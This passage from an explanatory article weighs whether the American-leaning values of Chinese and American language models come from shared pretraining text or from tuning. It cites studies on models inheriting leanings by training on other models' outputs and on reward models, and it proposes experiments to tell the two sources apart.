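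The evidence for similar tuning across developers is limited. Chat tuning apparently gave Llama a habit that GPT and Claude also have, so separate companies can arrive at the same leaning. But the four models that 404 Media lists for Cheung and colleagues' study are all American, so the finding isn't evidence about Chinese ones. When researchers have compared model families from several countries before and after tuning, the families moved in different directions.

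Liu, Xu and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's leanings by training on its outputs. They had copies of Llama with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, which covered pronouns, exam subjects and school mathematics, and then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. Although none of the questions asked for an opinion, the models trained on the Democratic-leaning copy's answers agreed with Democrats more than those trained on the Republican-leaning copy's answers. The same pattern held for education and religion. The effect was weakest in Qwen but still present.

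A model could therefore inherit another model's leanings by training on its outputs, even when the developer removes every opinion from the borrowed data. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to any commercial Chinese model. Its teacher models had strong leanings that the researchers chose, and a typical chatbot's leanings would be milder. Developers do train on other models' outputs, but the influence can also run from a Chinese model to an American one, as when DeepSeek trained small Llama models on R1's outputs.

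Reward models can also carry values from one country to another. The Chinese developer Skywork built three of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested on the American models Gemma and Llama. A company that used one of these three to tune a Chinese chatbot could pass on some of the American base model's leanings without using any American raters.

Baichuan2-13B and Yi-34B, both from 2023, already answered more like Americans, although their developers had had less time to collect other models' outputs. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because ChatGPT was available by then.

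The evidence somewhat favors shared pretraining text over tuning as the source of the common American leaning, mainly because the effects of tuning vary so much. The two could also reinforce each other. If pretraining makes American answers the default and the tuning data rarely touch on homosexuality or casual sex, tuning would leave the model's answers on those topics unchanged.

### What undisclosed data hide

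Researchers could test each stage's contribution directly by giving the World Values Survey questions to the base and finished versions of the same Chinese and American models, in both Chinese and English. Pretraining would be the main source of a lean towards Americans' answers if the base versions already showed it, and tuning would be if it appeared only in the finished versions. They could then tune a Qwen base and a Llama base on identical data and see whether the two models' answers became more similar.

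Even this would show only when the leaning entered. Finding out why would require data that most developers don't publish. Outsiders usually can't tell what share of a Chinese model's text was English, who rated its answers, or which other models wrote its example answers. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because developers can add question-and-answer text, or text written by other models, to the pretraining data. Web pages collected since 2023 contain chatbot output even if developers didn't mean to include it. A base model trained on those pages has learned partly from ChatGPT, so a leaning in it could support either explanation.

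Open-source models such as OLMo are the exception. Researchers could pretrain two small versions of OLMo, one mostly on English text and one mostly on Chinese, tune them identically and compare their answers. That would show whether the language mix can cause an American leaning. Finding out whether it did so in Qwen or DeepSeek would still require records that only their developers hold.
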